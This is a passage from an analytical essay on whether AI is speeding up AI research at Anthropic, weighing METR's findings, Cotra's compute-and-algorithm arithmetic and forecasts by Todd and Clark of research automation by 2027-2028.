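METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this finding. Chan and Huamani specify that neither a shortage of computing power nor a shortage of data was holding back Anthropic's progress. This is the most direct evidence against the data-shortage argument, because it comes from people who saw internal measurements. A doubling of the pace would be surprising if right answers were already the limiting resource.

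Still, a bottleneck can stay hidden until a company reaches it. In the 100-hour project, the human part takes 20 hours, which is a fifth of the total before automation and half of it once AI does the rest four times as fast. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR looked for them. Since the index measures well-specified tasks, it could keep rising quickly while a shortage of good judgement slowed everything else.

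Cotra argues that the doubling understates how much AI already helps. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose growing compute used to supply a third of progress and better algorithms two thirds. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms must contribute 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 instead of 2/3, which is 2.5 times as much. If each used to supply half, algorithms must contribute 3 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

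Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of the work. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective work. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase in total, and Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

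If better models speed up researchers further, and those researchers build better models sooner, progress could compound. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it holds only if AI's help keeps growing faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the same model, with compute again supplying a third of the original progress, doubling the pace the first time takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the original research work. Doubling it again, to four times the historical rate, requires algorithms to improve 5.5 times as fast. That takes about 30 times the original work, or almost five times as much effective work as the first doubling, even before ideas become harder to find. AI could supply this work because copying an agent is much easier than hiring a researcher, but the first doubling doesn't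 guarantee that a second will follow.

The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with people doing much of the work at their old speed. Cotra compares it to researchers living ten days for every day outside. The earlier formula allows this only if the work AI does not speed up originally took at most a tenth of their time. Either people's choices and judgements take less time than that, or AI has made them faster or partly unnecessary, or tenfold is too high. The agreement with staff estimates doesn't settle this, because METR itself has doubts about such surveys.

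Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates the trend in delegation from Anthropic's internal data. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. For either forecast to come true, AI must learn the judgement people now supply, or research must be able to proceed without it. Clark's date leaves two years for this, a long time if time horizons keep growing tenfold a year.

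But companies delegate the easiest and most checkable work first, so we can learn little about the last part from a rising share of delegated work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon. If an AI system made such contributions repeatedly, without people picking out the promising results afterwards, that would be much better evidence for these forecasts than another year of faster benchmark progress.
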